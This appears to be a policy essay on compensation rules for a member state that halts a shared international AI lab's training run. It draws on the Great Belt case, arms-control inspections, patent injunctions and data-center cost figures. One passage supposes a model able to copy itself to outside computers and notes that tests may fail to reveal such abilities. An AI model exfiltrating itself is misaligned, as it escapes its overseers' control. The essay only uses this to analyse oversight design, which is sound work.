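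Tullio Treves answered for Finland at the International Court of Justice's *Public sitting held on Thursday 4 July 1991* (1991). He said that no state had made such a request before and that the Court's rules did not provide for one. In the 1920s a judge had proposed letting the Court order security, but his colleagues did not adopt the idea. Treves also thought that a handful of wealthy Western legal systems could not establish a worldwide principle, particularly when they disagreed about fault. Even Finland's own statute, he argued, left compensation to an ordinary court, which would require fault.

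Treves's two broader objections matter more for a shared lab. He argued first that Denmark wanted Finland to pay reparation for an act that was not wrongful, when the only conceivable wrong would be a frivolous application. That is a good reason for a court not to invent strict liability, but states can still agree to it in a treaty. His second objection was that the prospect of having to pay would join "the already long list of factors" that discourage states from going to court. He added that everyone is already subject to national courts, whereas a state has to consent to an international one. Joining a shared lab is also voluntary, so a harsh payment clause could deter states from joining as well as from halting.

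Treves also argued that even if Denmark's figures were right, a prudent government would have held back anyway while the case was pending, so Finland had not caused the whole loss. A drafter could apply the same reasoning to a halt. If a careful lab would have paused a run for three days to investigate a warning, the halting state caused only the delay beyond those three days.

### What the Court decided and what it left open

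On July 29, 1991 the Court unanimously refused to stop the work. Denmark had promised that nothing would physically block the channel before the end of 1994, and the Court expected to decide the case by then. Finland had argued that the harm had already begun because buyers were hesitating and every contract Denmark signed made a redesign less likely. But the Court found no proof that the shipyards had lost any orders because of the bridge.

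Denmark asked for compensation only if the International Court of Justice ordered a stop. The Court did not order one, so it never had to rule on the request, and the case is not authority for or against strict liability between states. It is useful to a drafter for the arguments and because neither side could point to a settled rule.

The Court did leave Denmark with a different risk, that it might have to modify or dismantle the bridge if Finland won. Denmark had claimed that Finland should then receive only money, because altering the bridge would be too expensive. The Court would not rule out ordering such changes, and left Denmark to consider whether to slow down. In his declaration in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark) (Provisional Measures)*, Judge Nikolai Tarassov thought the order mattered mainly because it discouraged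 Denmark from creating a fait accompli.

A shared lab could use the same approach when its members can reverse a mistake. If they disagree about selling a model to businesses, for instance, the majority might go ahead at its own risk and withdraw the model if it loses the review. This would not work for a training run that could cause harm that no later ruling could undo.

Finland and Denmark settled on September 3, 1992. A week later, the International Court of Justice closed the case, *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1992), without recording the terms. Denmark agreed to pay 90 million kroner, and the bridge opened in 1998 with the clearance Denmark had planned. At the exchange rate in Denmark's pleadings, the payment was worth about $13 million, roughly 3% of the claimed cost of a three-year stop.

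The payment was close to Denmark's estimate of what the bridge would cost the Finnish company. Denmark's lawyers had told the Court that reassembling a rig's drilling tower on the far side of the bridge would cost less than $1 million, or at most $15 million in total over ten years. Finland had estimated $7.5 million to $13.75 million per rig and expected to build ten to twenty rigs, which would have brought the total to between $75 million and $275 million.

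Denmark, which had demanded compensation for a stop, ended up paying the state that wanted the work stopped. This need not have been improper, since Denmark may simply have found $13 million a reasonable price for removing a threat to a project costing billions. But at a lab that loses $30 million a day during a halt, the majority would have a strong reason to buy off the halting state whether or not its safety concern was real. A government acting on a pretext could count on this, so its private gain from a halt would include whatever it could get paid for lifting it. A treaty could reduce the temptation by banning such payments, or by requiring the reviewers to finish their work even if the parties settle.

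Denmark's proposed wording also had a gap. It required Finland to pay only if the Court rejected Finland's case, and the Court never ruled on the case. If the judges had stopped work on the bridge in 1991 and the parties had then settled in 1992, Denmark would have had to bargain for any compensation for the year of delay.

The two states also disputed Finland's timing. Denmark had told foreign embassies about a bridge in 1977 and again in 1987, but Finland did not react until 1989. Denmark's lawyers argued that by then the project was too far advanced to stop. Finland replied that a tunnel had remained possible until the end of the 1980s. For a shared lab, this suggests that one useful test of fault is how soon a member objects after learning of a danger. A member that learns of it during planning but waits until the chips are running has probably made its halt much more expensive than necessary,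 and the reviewers could reasonably ask why it waited.

### No liability among the space station partners

The partners in the International Space Station agreed in advance not to send one another such bills. Under Article 16 of their 1998 intergovernmental agreement, the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the participating European states waive claims against each other for damage arising from the station's operations, including lost revenue and loss of use of property. If one partner's mistake leaves another's laboratory module idle, the second partner normally absorbs the cost. Each partner must also make its contractors accept the waiver. The waiver's stated purpose is to encourage participation in space through the station.

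This *cross-waiver* would suit a shared lab because the members would have no loss to calculate and no security to arrange, and a government with a genuine concern would not have to weigh it against a possible bill. The rule on contractors would also be worth copying, because without it a power supplier or chip company might sue the halting state even after the member governments had agreed not to.

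The model from the previous section also supports a waiver for a large funder such as R, whose budget share already gives it enough reason not to halt needlessly. A waiver is less suitable for P, which bears little of the cost, or for any government that would profit from the delay.

The analogy is also weaker than it looks because the space station's waiver mostly deals with accidents, whereas a halt is always intentional. The waiver excludes willful misconduct, and copying that exception unchanged would invite a dispute over whether every unsuccessful halt qualifies. The treaty could instead limit the exception to halts ordered by a state that does not believe its stated safety reason. This would turn the waiver into a narrow form of fault-based liability.

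### Charging only for abuse

Two arms-control treaties have fault-based rules for something similar to a halt. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows any member to demand a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to block it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Afterwards the council examines whether the requesting state abused its right. If it did, Article IX requires the council to consider whether that state should bear "any of the financial implications of the challenge inspection".

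The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 makes an inspection harder to start, because at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must approve it. If the council finds a request frivolous or abusive and therefore refuses it or ends the inspection, Article IV allows the council to charge the requesting state for "the cost of any preparations made by the Technical Secretariat". The council can also suspend the state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

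Neither treaty makes a state pay merely because inspectors found nothing. The costs they cover are also modest. The nuclear treaty covers only the organization's preparations. The chemical convention's "financial implications" might include a factory's lost output, but the phrase more naturally refers to the cost of the inspection itself. At a shared lab, preparing for a review might cost a few million dollars, while the idle month would cost $900 million. A drafter who wants to compensate the other members would need a much broader clause.

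The convention's voting rule may be more useful than its charge. A halt that one state can order alone is much like a challenge inspection, since both go ahead unless other states block them. Giving members 12 hours to reject an obviously frivolous halt by a large majority would cost the example lab at most $15 million. The vote would do little to stop a halt made on a pretext but backed by a respectable safety case, because few members would want to overrule such a case in half a day.

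These clauses offer almost no evidence about how states behave. In the first 25 years after the chemical convention took effect in 1997, no member requested a challenge inspection. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so no state has been able to request an inspection under it. The threat of paying might have deterred abusive requests, but so might the diplomatic consequences of accusing another government, which would deter honest requests too. Likewise, if a lab's members never used their power to halt it, that would not show that the charge was set correctly.

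Idaho applies a fault-based rule earlier in the process, without waiting for a final finding of bad faith. Its Bad Faith Assertions of Patent Infringement Act protects companies from abusive patent demands. If a company shows a reasonable likelihood that a patent holder has acted in bad faith, the court must require the patent holder to post a bond covering the company's expected legal costs and likely damages.

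A federal court in Idaho used the act to order an $8 million bond from companies asserting patents against the chipmaker Micron. They appealed, arguing that federal patent law overrides the act. In December 2025, in *Micron Technology v. Longhorn IP*, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit dismissed the appeals because it lacked jurisdiction at that stage. This left the bond in place, and the court did not decide whether federal patent law overrides the act.

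Under the Idaho approach, most halts of a shared lab would require no security, but a suspicious one would. The act also lists signs of bad faith, such as failing to identify the patent or to compare it with the accused product before making demands. Treaty drafters could write a similar list, which might include a halt order that names no specific hazard, a refusal to give inspectors the evidence, or a halt that begins just before a vote on the halting state's budget contribution. None of these signs alone would prove that the halt was a pretext. For example, a government might withhold evidence to protect an intelligence source.

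### Whether reviewers can recognize fault

The usual objection to a fault-based rule is that governments rarely leave proof of their motives. How much this matters depends on how often the reviewers would find fault in each kind of halt. In the previous section's example, the government acting on a pretext gains $200 million from the delay, and the sincere government values its halt at $150 million. Under strict liability, the pretextual government loses the review 90% of the time and the sincere one loses 30% of the time, so any charge between about $222 million and $500 million deters only the pretextual government.

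Now suppose that the treaty charges only for bad faith, and that reviewers recognize a pretext 40% of the time and wrongly accuse a sincere government 5% of the time. The charge must exceed $500 million ($200 million divided by 0.4) to deter the pretextual government, but it could rise to almost $3 billion before the sincere government gave up its halt. These percentages are invented, but they show that a fault-based rule can be better than a strict one at deterring pretextual halts without deterring sincere ones, even if it misses most abuses.

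Under the strict rule, the pretextual government is three times as likely to pay as the sincere one. Under the fault-based rule, it is eight times as likely, so the fault-based rule separates the two better. If the reviewers accused sincere governments 20% of the time instead of 5%, the fault-based ratio would fall to two, and the strict rule would separate them better.

A fault-based rule also needs a larger charge, because fewer halts lead to payment. If the members limit the charge to the actual loss of $900 million, it will deter this government only if the reviewers recognize at least 22% of pretexts. Below that rate, the members would have to charge more than the loss or accept that some governments will find abuse profitable.

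Asking reviewers to judge honesty is also risky, because governments may be reluctant to accuse a partner of lying, and a small member may have fewer allies on the reviewing body than a large one. Carelessness is easier to assess because reviewers can look at what the halting state knew, whom it consulted and whether a shorter or narrower halt would have been enough. A clause could therefore base fault on conduct that leaves a record and treat proof of motive as an additional ground.

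### Charging whenever the halt fails

European courts have done the most to work out what strict liability should mean for a temporary order. Article 9(7) of the European Union's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property lets a court award a defendant "appropriate compensation" if the court revokes a temporary order or later finds no infringement, or if the order lapses through the applicant's conduct. The directive does not specify whether the applicant must have been at fault.

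In *Bayer Pharma v Richter* (2019), Bayer had obtained orders in Hungary that took two rivals' contraceptives off the market, and its patent later proved invalid. Hungarian law could deny the rivals compensation because they had launched their products without first challenging the patent. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this rule, provided that the national court considered all the circumstances, including the parties' conduct. The Court held that the end of an interim order does not by itself prove that the order was unjustified. It also worried that automatic liability could discourage patent holders from seeking protection, which is close to Treves's objection in the Great Belt case.

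In the Finnish case *Mylan v Gilead* (2024), Gilead had obtained an order against Mylan's generic HIV drug, and the Finnish courts later annulled the protection on which the order rested. Mylan claimed more than €2 million. By then Finnish law imposed strict liability for such orders, whatever its position in 1991. The Court of Justice also allowed this, as long as the judge could adjust the award to reflect the circumstances, including any part the defendant had played in its own loss.

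Together, the two rulings allow EU countries to choose either rule but require some flexibility in how they apply it. At a shared lab, a strict clause could make the halting state liable without proof of fault but reduce what it owes if the lab had hidden test results, ignored an earlier warning or failed to put its idle chips to other uses. These reductions would give the majority a reason to cooperate before a halt becomes necessary.

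Canada's drug regulations are procedurally closer to a single-member halt, because no judge decides whether the delay should begin. If a patent holder sues in time after a generic manufacturer challenges its patent, the government normally can't approve the generic drug for up to 24 months. If the lawsuit fails, section 8 of the Patented Medicines (Notice of Compliance) Regulations makes the patent holder liable for the manufacturer's losses during the delay. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that the lawsuit was unreasonable. The patent holder can avoid this liability by giving up the automatic delay when it sues.

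The Canadian arrangement suggests letting a member stop the lab's work without first persuading anyone, provided it accepts liability for doing so. A member that doesn't want that risk could demand an urgent review while the run continues. This choice would be fair for many concerns, but not when the member believes that harm is days away, because it would have to choose between a possible $900 million debt and a review that might finish too late.

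In both precedents, the companies also keep most of the benefit of the delay, whereas P would share the benefit of stopping a dangerous run with every other member. Strict liability for the whole loss would therefore discourage P far more than it discourages Gilead or Bayer.

Under the law of the sea, the party that pays compensation may be acting for everyone. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or certain other conduct. If the suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them, the ship must be compensated for any loss. The warship's state can therefore owe compensation even if the captain acted reasonably and lawfully. This answers Treves's point about paying for an act that is not wrongful, since states have agreed to do so.

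Article 106 of the same convention sets a fault-based rule for seizing a suspected pirate ship, under which the seizing state is liable if it acted without adequate grounds. A single treaty can therefore contain both kinds of rule. A seizure is usually a greater intrusion than a boarding, so the more serious act doesn't always carry the stricter liability. Article 110 is only a partial guide to a lab. Delaying a merchant ship for a few hours costs very little compared with a month of idle computing, so the duty to compensate is less likely to deter a navy from boarding than to deter a member state from halting a lab.

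Strict liability is easier to administer than fault-based liability because the reviewers don't have to investigate motives. It also gives members a reason to check their evidence and keep halts short. But it makes a sincere government pay for reviewers' mistakes, which become more expensive as the charge rises. A strict rule is therefore much easier to justify if the charge is a small fraction of the loss. If the bill is near $900 million, requiring fault is probably worth the difficulty of proving abuse because it protects honest members.

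### Four reasons a halt might not be upheld

Strict and fault-based clauses both depend on the review, but a finding of "not upheld" can cover at least four situations. Suppose P halts the example lab because it suspects that a model in training can copy itself to outside computers.

Inspectors may test the model thoroughly and establish that it can't do what P feared. In that case the halt provided only reassurance, and a strict rule should make P pay. Under a fault-based rule, P should pay only if it relied on evidence without making the checks a careful government would have made, or if it never believed its own claim of danger.

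The danger may instead remain unproven. The model might fail to copy itself in the tests, leaving the inspectors unsure whether it is unable to or the tests were inadequate. This will probably be common in AI, because failing to elicit a dangerous ability doesn't show that the model lacks it. The treaty must then specify who bears the burden of proof. Article 110 of the law-of-the-sea convention uses the word "unfounded", which fits a suspicion that someone has disproved better than one that remains in doubt.

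Charging members for halts when the danger can't be proven would make a strict rule much harsher. If inspectors can prove only half of the real dangers, a member that correctly stops a dangerous run has a 50% chance of owing the charge. In the previous section's example of a $9 billion disaster, P would refuse to halt even a run it knew was dangerous if the charge exceeded $180 million. When the evidence remains inconclusive, it seems better to share the loss through the budget, unless P's evidence at the time was too weak to justify a halt.

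The lab may also have fixed the danger during the halt. For example, engineers might block the model's route to outside computers before the reviewers report, making the run safe to continue. If the reviewers ask only whether the danger exists now, they will reject the halt that led to the repair. Something similar happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when a new filter removed the stated reason for the US government's order but didn't settle whether the order had been necessary.

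The German formula in Magid's survey deals with this well, because the applicant pays only if the order was unjustified "from its inception." A lab treaty could similarly direct reviewers to judge a halt on the facts at the time of the order. The American test for a "wrongfully enjoined" defendant depends instead on whether the defendant turned out to have had the right to act. Canada's wording would cause a different problem, because a patent holder can become liable by discontinuing its lawsuit. If a lab treaty treated withdrawal as defeat, P would have a reason to maintain its halt after the repair until it obtained a favorable ruling.

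Reviewers would still need to check that the repair was connected to P's complaint, because engineers can find something to improve in almost any idle system, and P could present an unrelated change as vindication. They would also need to ask whether the lab could have made the repair without stopping. If it could, P might be at fault for ordering a full halt, even though the danger was real.

Finally, the review may come too late. The training run may be obsolete, the evidence may be gone, or the parties may have settled, as Finland and Denmark did. Nobody will have established that the halt was wrong, so neither liability rule should make the halting state pay by default. But a government that halted on a pretext will delay the review if lateness always cancels the debt, and the majority will have the same incentive if lateness always creates one. When Canadian courts assess compensation,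 they can consider conduct that slowed the case. Lab reviewers could similarly assign the cost to whichever side withheld documents or access. If neither side caused the delay, the members could share the loss.

The following table applies these judgments. In every row, if the rule is no liability, the members share the loss in proportion to their budget shares.

| Finding | Fault-based liability | Strict liability |
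|---|---|---|
| The danger was absent | Pays if the halt was careless, frivolous or in bad faith | Pays |
| The danger was unproven | Pays only if it had too little evidence to act, or acted in bad faith | Does not pay, unless the treaty puts the burden of proof on the halting state |
| The lab fixed the danger during the halt | Does not pay, unless it carelessly ordered a full stop for a repair that did not need one | Does not pay |
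| The review came too late | Does not pay, unless it obstructed the review or evidence shows bad faith | Does not pay, unless it obstructed the review |

Some halts will be justified only in part. At the International Court of Justice's *Public sitting held on Monday 1 July 1991* (1991), Koskenniemi conceded that stopping the entire Great Belt project for two years might not seem reasonable, and asked for a general order that let Denmark choose how to keep the passage open. Denmark replied that none of the technical alternatives was practical, so such an order would stop the whole project anyway. A lab's reviewers could face the same disagreement over whether engineers could have isolated one model and let other work continue. If they found that ten days of P's 30-day halt were justified, a strict rule should count only the other twenty, or $600 million of the loss, toward the charge.

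## Measuring what a halt costs

The $600 million in the last example, like every other bill for the example lab, is based on an assumed cost of $30 million a day. A payment clause needs a firmer basis, because after a failed halt the other members will argue for a high figure and the halting state for a low one. A fair bill would start with what the lab keeps paying during the halt and subtract the value of anything else it does with the chips. Estimating the cost of late results is a separate and much harder problem.

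### The daily cost of a gigawatt

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, models a typical one-gigawatt data center that a large American cloud company owns and runs. The site costs $8.5 billion a year, or $23.3 million a day. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an up-front cost of $38 billion and running costs of $0.9 billion a year, with servers making up 60% of the total. That implies roughly this daily bill:

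- $14.0 million for servers
- $6.8 million for networking, buildings, substations and land
- $2.5 million for electricity, maintenance, site staff and other running costs

Most of the cost of a halt is for equipment the lab has already bought. The halt doesn't add to this cost, but the lab gets nothing in return for it while the chips sit idle. Epoch AI spreads the purchase price over the equipment's useful life and adds a return on the money tied up in it. This comes to 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings. The lab can't recover the value of an idle month later, because chips lose value mainly when better ones appear, whether or not anyone is using them.

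Electricity is the main cost that a halt can reduce. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% and a further 14% for cooling and other overheads, which comes to about $1.6 million a day. The lab saves the full amount only if it switches everything off and pays only for the power it uses. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, the lab must pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use it, so it might save nothing.

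The data-center model leaves out two other costs of a halt, the research staff and restarting the training run. A thousand researchers and engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $2.7 million a day, although they can do other useful work during a halt. The cost of restarting depends on the last *checkpoint*, a copy of the partly trained model that labs save regularly and can resume training from. If the halting state lets engineers save one before stopping, the lab loses almost no finished work. If the stop is abrupt, the lab loses all work since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to get thousands of machines working together again.

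### A low and a high estimate

The biggest uncertainty is how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's annual cost figure falls to about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and rises to about $13 billion if it lasts three. The estimates below combine these figures with invented figures for staff and restarting. The low case has 500 research staff at $500,000 each, full savings on electricity and no computing time lost to the restart. The middle case has 1,000 staff at $1 million each and loses one day of computing to the restart. The high case has 2,000 staff at $1 million each and loses two days.

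| Daily cost, in millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 19.2 | 23.3 | 35.6 |
| Electricity saved | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Research staff | 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Restart, spread over 30 days | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Total per day | 18.3 | 26.8 | 43.5 |
| Total for 30 days | 549 | 804 | 1,305 |

The assumed $30 million a day is therefore reasonable but slightly above the middle estimate. Newer chips would raise the estimate closer to that figure. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power. Raising Epoch AI's capital costs in proportion and substituting Foxconn's power bill gives about $11 billion a year, or $30 million a day, excluding research staff.

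Estimates of the construction cost vary less than one might expect from the range of assumed chip lifetimes. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate of about $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein, against $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia, which sells the chips. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* was $44 billion. A drafter can take the actual cost from the lab's invoices. Those invoices won't show how long the chips will last, so the members should agree on a depreciation period when they sign.

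A lab that rents its chips could face a much larger bill. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or about $41 million a day. In *SpaceX*, an analysis of the company's securities filing, robonomics estimated that the chips draw about 590 megawatts, which implies a rent of roughly $25 billion per gigawatt a year, or about $68 million a day. That is more than twice the example lab's cost, though the estimate depends on a guess about which chips Anthropic is renting. Rent also includes the owner's profit and reflects how scarce chips were when the parties signed.

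Either side can end the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice. A shared lab on the same terms would owe the full rent throughout a 30-day halt, even if it gave notice on the first day.

The bill should also depend on how much computing the halt stops. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. If a shared lab grew to that size, halting a single training run might affect only a small part of its computing. Unlike a fixed sum per halt, a rate per gigawatt would remain usable as the lab grew.

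### What the lab can do with idle chips

All these totals assume that the chips do nothing. The members' actual loss is

*value of the stopped run − value of the next-best use of the same chips*

Nobody knows what an unfinished model is worth, so the cost of the computing has to serve as the estimate of the run's value. This is tolerable because the members presumably wouldn't have funded the run if they had expected it to be worth less than it cost.

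Chips that train one model can usually train another, run safety tests or answer paying users' requests. In a filing that Willison (2026) quotes, for example, SpaceX describes training its Grok 5 model at one site while renting capacity at that site and another to Anthropic.

Suppose the example lab finds other work for 70% of its capacity. If that work were worth as much as the stopped run, the loss would fall from $30 million to $9 million a day, or $270 million over 30 days. But the lab had presumably ranked the stopped run first, so the other work is probably worth less. If it is worth 80% as much, the lab recovers 56% of the value (70% × 80%) and loses $13.2 million a day. If it also takes three days to move the work over, the bill is

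3 × $30 million + 27 × $13.2 million = $446 million

This is about half the original $900 million. It would also halve the charge that gives member P the right incentive in the earlier model, from $8.1 million to about $4 million.

How much the lab can recover depends partly on the market. In early 2026, a lab with spare chips could have rented them out easily. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of AI chip, and that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

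By November the rental market had weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing chips back to SpaceX, which had cut its rent for newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. A shared lab trying to rent out idle chips that month would also have competed with other AI developers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that some of them had more capacity than they could use. The same halt could therefore have cost the members much more in November than in March.

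A shared lab may also have good reason not to rent its machines to outsiders, whose software could put its model weights at risk. In that case the fair comparison is with work the lab could do itself, such as safety tests, which may also settle the dispute sooner. The members should agree in advance how to value these tests, because a majority that opposed the halt would be tempted to call them worthless.

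The majority might also leave chips idle to increase the bill. Contract law usually addresses this with a duty to mitigate, under which an injured party can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. For a lab, this would mean subtracting the value of the work it could have done, whether or not it did it. The bill also depends on how the halt is worded. If P stops one model, the lab can reassign almost all of its chips, but if P stops all training, it rules out much of the work that would have reduced P's bill.

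### The cost of getting results late

Even if the lab kept every chip busy, the stopped model would arrive a month late. The cost of this delay could be close to nothing or more than the cost of idle compute, depending largely on what rivals do.

Suppose the finished model would earn $500 million a month while it led the market, and without a halt would lead for three months, earning $1.5 billion in total. If rivals keep working during a 30-day halt, the lead shrinks to two months and the members lose $500 million. If rivals pause too, the lab still earns the full $1.5 billion, but one month later, which costs only about $10 million at 8% annual interest. The delay cost of the same halt is therefore about fifty times higher when rivals keep working.

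Published estimates of how quickly rivals catch up don't narrow this range much. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by three months on certain capabilities, but by more than six months in general. A 30-day halt would use up a third of the first lead and less than a sixth of the second. Rivals also build larger data centers during a halt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 10% a month on average.

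It is also hard to predict how quickly newer chips will make the lab's own chips less valuable. The price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the hourly rent of an H100 at $6.62 in late 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025. A forecast that extended this decline would have been too low, because the index was still $2.80 in March 2026. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by the price-data company Ornn Data (2026), disputes the common assumption that each new Nvidia generation makes the previous one obsolete, arguing that demand for running open models keeps older chips useful. Ornn has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on chip prices, but the rise in H100 contract prices supports its argument.

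Whatever the rate, a bill shouldn't count this loss of value as a delay cost, because the daily charge for servers already includes it. Double counting is also a risk if the lab rents extra chips after the halt and finishes the run on schedule. The members then pay for the extra chips but lose nothing from lateness, so a bill for both the idle chips and a month's delay would charge for the same month twice.

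Delayed results may also be better. The 2016 plan for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that an international project is building in France, began with a brief test of a partly built machine. ITER Organization's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* describes a revised plan from 2024 that reaches full magnetic energy in 2036, three years late, and starts using deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039, four years late. But the machine will be more complete when it starts, its inner wall will be made of a more suitable metal, and its first experiments will produce useful research. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* reports that experiments with deuterium alone would begin in 2035, when the old plan had scheduled deuterium-tritium. Calculating the cost of the delay would require pricing all these changes.

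An AI lab could easily face the same problem. If engineers spend the month of a halt improving the training data, the model arrives later but performs better.

### Whether to charge for delay

The main reasons to leave delay cost out of the bill are that nobody can measure it well and that the majority would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. If members believe the lab is about to build something worth trillions of dollars, even a small share of that value would be far more than most governments could pay. A member with a sincere concern would have to consider the largest claim the others might make as well as the most likely award. A lab treaty could count revenue under signed contracts and ignore forecasts of what AI might be worth, much as Denmark, in its claim against Finland, put a figure on lost tolls but not on wider economic harm.

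But a government acting on a pretext wants the delay itself, so excluding delay cost lets it pay too little for what it wants. Reusing idle chips makes this worse, because a lab that limits its losses would be easier to obstruct. If the example lab found equally valuable work for 90% of its chips, the idle-compute cost of a 30-day halt would be only $90 million, well below the roughly $222 million needed to deter the pretextual government in the earlier example.

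This objection is correct, but adding the members' delay cost to every bill would be a crude remedy. What the members lose from a late AI model may have little to do with what the halting state gains, and a member that halted in good faith would face the same larger bill. A fixed supplement for delay, charged only when reviewers find bad faith, would fall on the governments it is meant to deter. For other failed halts, it is probably better to accept some undercharging, because overcharging did far more damage in the earlier model.

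### A fixed tariff or proof of actual loss

The members can fix a daily rate when they write the treaty, or they can wait until a halt has failed and make the lab prove what it lost. Construction contracts often use the first method, through a *liquidated-damages* clause that sets the compensation for a breach in advance, such as a fixed sum for each day a building is late. English courts enforce such a clause unless the sum is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in punctual work, and American courts generally ask whether it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove. The American test is a useful check on a treaty's daily rate, even though a halt that the treaty permits isn't a breach and states can agree to any price. A rate of $30 million a day that is reasonable when the chips are idle would be excessive if 90% of them were busy.

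Requiring proof of actual loss should in principle produce a more accurate bill, but ITER's experience suggests this would be difficult at a joint project. Members mostly contribute components instead of cash, and ITER Organization notes that most of their governments don't have to publish what these cost. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* describes a draft document for the US Congress that put the cost of reaching the first test at €18 billion to €22 billion, extrapolating from Europe's estimate for its own share. Extrapolating from the American estimate gave €44 billion, which the document called "highly inaccurate", partly because American procurement costs much more. If members of a shared lab contribute chips, buildings and power, they could disagree just as widely about the value of an idle month.

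ITER's published costs also don't yield a reliable daily rate. According to Physics Today's *ITER governing council pushes schedule back five years and trims budget* (2016), the project's start slipped by five years and it needed just under €4 billion more, or about €2.2 million for each day of delay. The 2024 plan added four years to the deuterium-tritium date and €5 billion to the cost, or about €3.4 million a day, though the members were still reviewing the €5 billion figure. Neither daily rate measures the cost of waiting alone. In 2016 the project saved money by postponing some components, and the 2024 figure includes design changes. The organization also attributed the later delay to the pandemic and faulty components. If one member had stopped work for a month during those years, an accountant would have struggled to separate the loss it caused from the rest.

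If losses are proved only after a halt, the halting state also can't know what the halt will cost when it decides whether to order one. The estimates for a 30-day halt of the example lab run from $270 million, if 70% of the chips are on equally valuable work, to $1.3 billion, or 6.5% of P's GDP, in the high case. P would have to decide within hours whether to risk that much, using accounts that the lab controls. The other members can't be sure of recovering their losses either, since courts sometimes refuse damages when the proof is weak.

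A tariff removes most of this uncertainty but can become outdated. The members could link it to a market index, but it would be safer to have an independent accountant reset the rate each year from the lab's invoices and the agreed life of its chips. SemiAnalysis calculates its index every hour from several kinds of seller and rejects implausible jumps, which makes it hard to manipulate. But a rate of $30 million a day that followed the H100 index from early 2024 would have fallen to about $14.6 million by January 2026, even though the lab's buildings and staff had become no cheaper. The rate would also depend on which series the members chose. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite index fell slightly while SemiAnalysis' price for one-year contracts rose by almost 40%.

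The most workable clause is probably a daily tariff per gigawatt with a standard deduction for reuse. At $30 million a day, if the treaty counted reused chips at 80% of their normal value, a halt with 70% reuse would cost $13.2 million a day. Reviewers would need to establish only how long the halt lasted, how much capacity it stopped and how much of that capacity the lab could have reused. The treaty could let the halting state prove that the real loss was lower but not let the lab claim that it was higher. This rule would sometimes leave part of the other members' losses uncovered, but a government considering a halt would know the most that each day could cost.

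## Setting the amount and form of the bond

A daily tariff sets what a halting state owes if its halt fails, but the other members still have to collect the money from a government that may be short of funds or unwilling to pay. American courts deal with this risk by requiring the applicant to post security before they order anyone to stop. Their practice is a useful guide to choosing the sum and paying it out, but it relies on insurers that will guarantee the applicant's payment and on courts that can seize assets, and a lab's members can't count on either.

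### How an American injunction bond works

Rule 65(c) in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a preliminary injunction only if the applicant "gives security in an amount that the court considers proper". The security is meant to cover the costs and damages of anyone found to have been "wrongfully enjoined or restrained". The same condition applies to a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can issue before a full hearing.

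A dispute over sports betting shows how a judge might set the amount. In 2014 the main American sports leagues asked a federal court to stop an association of racehorse owners and trainers from taking sports bets at a New Jersey racetrack. According to the Third Circuit's *NCAA v. Governor of New Jersey* (2019), the association certified that it would lose $1,170,219 a week. The leagues didn't contest that number but argued that they shouldn't have to post a bond. The judge set the bond at $1.7 million for the first two weeks, which he thought was "on the high side", and doubled it when he extended the order for another two. The association's estimate came to about $4.7 million over the four weeks, so the $3.4 million bond covered less than three-quarters of the claimed loss.

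*The Risk of a Preliminary Answer* (Crouch, 2026) explains that applicants rarely deposit cash. They usually buy the bond from a surety, typically a large insurance company, for an annual premium equal to a small percentage of the sum. The surety files a written promise with the court to pay up to that amount, and for a large bond it often demands collateral from the applicant. If the defendant wins, the defendant can ask the same court to enforce the promise without bringing a separate lawsuit. The surety pays the defendant and then recovers the money from the applicant, so it loses only if the applicant can't pay. It therefore has more reason to examine the applicant's finances than the strength of its case, and a poor government may struggle to get a bond even if it has good evidence.

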